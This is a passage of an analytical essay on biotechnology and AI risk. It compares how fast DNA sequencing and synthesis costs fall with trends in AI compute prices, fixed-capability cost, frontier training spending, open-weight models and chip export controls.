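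The drug comparison seems weak for synthetic DNA. An illegal drug trade can survive because huge numbers of people want drugs, but even the legal market for synthetic genes is small. A university or drug company also has little reason to buy from a criminal supplier if screening is quick. The comparison works better for a ban on basic laboratory equipment, which many harmless people want. Someone planning an attack doesn't have to join the network, so openness may do more to prevent what Carlson calls "bioerror", the accidental creation or release of something dangerous.

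Screening also avoids much of Carlson's objection to bans, since legitimate customers can still buy DNA. It gives suppliers a record of who ordered what, the sort of knowledge he hoped to get from open networks. His worry about slowing defensive research still applies and is a good reason to keep the checks fast.

### Whether this wave is different

Suleyman supports the fourth premise partly by counting general-purpose technologies, inventions such as writing or electricity that make many others possible. According to the extracts from Principus, seven appeared in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. This count measures how often such technologies appear, not how fast each one spreads or whether anyone can control it. Jackson and colleagues cite more direct evidence from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who found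 that the time a technology takes to reach wide adoption falls by more than four years for each decade later it appears.

A review of the book from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional military education, calls it "overly alarmist" and finds its constant justification of its main claim monotonous. The reviewer praises the book's research and recommends it as a starting point, but complains that it lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology. That complaint is a little harsh, since chapter 5 is devoted to the subject, though it is only 13 pages long, compared with 28 for the chapter on AI.

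Other readers disagree that the book is alarmist. Esvelt, who helped run the test of DNA suppliers, calls it "refreshingly balanced" in a blurb for the book. The criticism is fair for the seminar scene, where Suleyman repeats a claim about a billion deaths without examining it, but less so for the practical proposals, several of which would make sense even if the risk were much smaller.

The premise that the new technologies are moving faster than earlier ones is only partly true for biology, because sequencing costs no longer fall faster than Moore's law and gene prices have stalled. Whether it holds for AI depends on which cost one measures.

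## Which AI costs fall in the same way, and which do not

"The cost of AI" can mean at least three things. Computing power per dollar is the performance a dollar buys in AI chips. Fixed-capability cost is the price, at a given date, of a set level of AI performance, such as a certain score on a science exam. Frontier training cost is the cost of training the most capable model of its time. Since 2023, computing power has become cheaper at about the pace of Moore's law, and a fixed capability has become cheaper much faster. Over the same period, training the best models has become far more expensive.

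### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing power halves every 21 months, compared with 24 months for Moore's law. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 16 to 27 months, so the two rates may well be the same.

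To get this figure, Epoch adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers paid for them. It uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real workloads may not reach. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The chips themselves have become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. As with the DNA synthesizers in Carlson's data, better output per dollar doesn't mean the machine is cheap to buy, though people can rent computing power instead.

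### What a fixed capability costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a longer Epoch report on fixed-capability cost. The researchers used five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. For different dates, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score with the models then available. They counted the cost of the whole answer, so a model with a low price per token (a word or part of a word) doesn't look cheap if it needs many more tokens to answer correctly.

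The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The formula used above for DNA gives a halving time of 12 × 0.693 / 2.56 = 3.2 months.

Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. That is a halving time of less than two months, much shorter than the average. Costs fall by 66% a quarter when a capability is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

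The rate also depends on the test. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on one hard mathematics test changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Sequencing costs had similar sudden drops, such as the fall of two thirds in 2015 after a flat period.

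Roodman and Bye compare AI with DNA sequencing, but not DNA synthesis. They find that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than sequencing did, which is about right over NHGRI's whole series, where the cost halved every 14 months. However, this compares roughly three years of detailed data from a young AI market with two decades of sequencing data. In sequencing's fastest four years, its cost halved every 4.9 months, and AI is getting cheaper only about one and a half times as fast as that. It is too early to know whether AI is going through a similar burst.

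*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds slower falls. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that gave the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a halving time of 3.6 to 5.2 months. The rate varied widely with the difficulty of the target. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

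*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, based on 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. For models of equal capability, the price of a token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a halving time of 16 months. Other versions of the calculation give halving times of 9 to 24 months. Half of the fall came in two months, when cheap new models appeared, and the price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

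These results are compatible because Zhu measured the price of a token across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to get a result. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but found no clear trend. Those data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest options, too few to test Epoch's estimate. The lowest price seems more relevant to the spread of AI, since someone who wants a capability doesn't have to pay the average price.

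Benchmark contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, is a problem for every estimate of this kind. Zhu found signs consistent with contamination in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the measured fall in price by more than half in two of three versions of the calculation. If a newer model scores 75% partly because the test questions were in its training data, it doesn't have the same capability as an older model with the same score, and the true fall in cost is smaller than measured.

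A good test score also doesn't mean that a model can do real work well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### What the best models cost

The cost of training frontier models is rising. Epoch AI estimates that spending on training large models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling about every nine and a half months. In 2023 dollars, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 about $500 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year, and its other figures imply a similar rate. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold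 a year, the cost grows by 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4-fold a year.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and still shows roughly a tenfold rise in training cost since GPT-4. Epoch's data cover only some models, so this probably means that it had no estimate yet for a run more expensive than Grok 4's. In 2024 Epoch forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organizations.

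These estimates cover the hardware and energy for the final training run but not staff or earlier experiments, so the full cost of developing a model is higher. The companies' total spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes serving its customers.

Using the best available model has become more expensive too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price of a token generally fell, because the models were larger and used more tokens to reason. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run one version of o3 on a set of puzzles. Matching the previous year's performance still gets much cheaper each year.

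### The comparison with DNA

The table sets these rates beside those for DNA.

| What | Period | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a human genome | 2001–2022 | 14 months |
| – fastest four years | 2007–2011 | 4.9 months |
| Gene synthesis, per base | 1999–2017 | 21 months |
| Oligos, per base | 2000–2017 | 79 months |
| Computing power (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 21 months |
| Fixed-capability cost (Roodman and Bye) | 2023–2026 | 3.2 months |
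| Fixed-capability cost (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Price of a token at equal capability (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 16 months |
| Frontier training cost (Epoch AI) | since 2016 | none; doubles every 9.5 months |

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability is the closest match to NHGRI's cost per genome. NHGRI priced a human genome of a set quality, let the method change, and counted the extra sequencing that newer machines needed. Epoch likewise fixes the score a model must reach and counts any extra tokens a newer model needs to reach it. Computing power per dollar is more like the cost per raw megabase of DNA, because it measures the machine's output without accounting for how much output is needed.

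The cost of training frontier models has no counterpart in DNA technology. The closest comparison is the Human Genome Project, which also spent heavily to do something for the first time. But the human genome has a fixed length, so once the project had sequenced it, nobody had to sequence a larger one. AI companies keep training larger models because their product is never finished.

The two costs are connected, though, because users can pay 0.04 cents a question for GPT-5.6 Luna only after somebody has trained the model. Similarly, NHGRI's later estimates assume that a reference genome already exists.

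### Whether prices reflect costs

The AI figures in the table for fixed capability are based on prices, which can stay below suppliers' costs for years, as they did in DNA synthesis. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr guessed that the curve would be much flatter if it included the losses of AI companies.

Some of those losses have been large. In December 2025 Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion for that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. But such losses also include spending on research and on training future models, so they don't show that a company charges less for an answer than it costs to produce. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Cash flow isn't profit, but this figure suggests that at least one leading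 company isn't simply using investors' money to attract customers.

Subsidies also can't explain much of a fall this large. Even if o3's price covered its full cost and GPT-5.6 Luna's covers only a tenth of its cost, the real cost of the exam question would still have fallen about 72-fold, halving every three months instead of every two.

Prices of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, provide a better check. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used these prices and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data. This is well below 13-fold, but it probably reflects a real saving.

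### Copying a model and running it

A model's trained parameters, or weights, are numbers in a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer has published the file, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone can likewise download a published DNA sequence, but the sequence does nothing until someone makes the molecule.

After that the two differ, because cells copy their own DNA, while a model needs computing power every time somebody uses it. A million answers take roughly a million times as much computing power as one. Physical supplies therefore limit AI for as long as people use it, whereas the main limit on DNA in biology comes at the start. Continued use also means demand for computing power doesn't run out the way demand for a synthetic gene does, so suppliers have a better reason to keep lowering prices.

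A company that keeps a model's weights private runs the model on computers it controls, so it can monitor or refuse customers, much as a DNA supplier can screen orders. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids those checks, as does the owner of a benchtop DNA synthesizer. The model user probably has the easier task, because a downloaded model is ready to use, while the short strands from a synthesizer need further work.

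The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because closed ones are becoming cheaper too. This is a good argument about customers who only want a low price, but it doesn't apply to people whom a closed supplier would turn away.

### Chips as a point of control

Carlson saw no equivalent of fissile material in biology, but AI has something closer to one in advanced chips, which are hard to make and come from few companies. Buyers spent roughly $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, at least 80% of it on Nvidia's designs, according to Epoch's sales data. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because they use close to a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes.

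Some chips get past the export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. That would buy about 115,000 Nvidia H100s at Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000 each. This is a lot of computing power for most purposes, but less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips has an estimated 7% of that capacity. Export controls and scarcity therefore still seem able to keep a rival from matching the largest sites, even if they can't cut off its supply of chips entirely.

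The comparison with fissile material is weaker for any fixed level of ability, because the computing power needed to run a model of that ability falls each year, while the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb doesn't shrink much. If better algorithms cut that computing power to a third each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 37 of the same chips in three years. In a 2025 review, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Nobody can control consumer graphics cards the way governments control uranium. Limits on chips can delay access to a given ability and restrict how many copies of a model one group can run, but they probably can't keep that ability scarce for long.

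### How far AI models have spread

Gundlach and colleagues describe open-weight models as trailing the frontier by a few months to a year. In their data up to November 2025, open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, and closed models had the highest scores.

Chinese developers work in what Stewart calls a "heavily open-weight ecosystem", so companies elsewhere can't end the supply of open-weight models by keeping their own weights private.

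Overall use of AI is growing fast too. Stewart mentions data showing that near-daily use has more than doubled, and an Epoch estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist. The estimate is an upper bound, based on agents running on cheap models. Neither figure separates open models from closed ones, so both are weak evidence about whether suppliers are losing control.

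The most capable models have spread much less. Epoch AI names five companies at the frontier of AI computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind the best models on sale, but some of the strongest models are unreleased. Open models are therefore further behind the leading companies' best models than the published lag.
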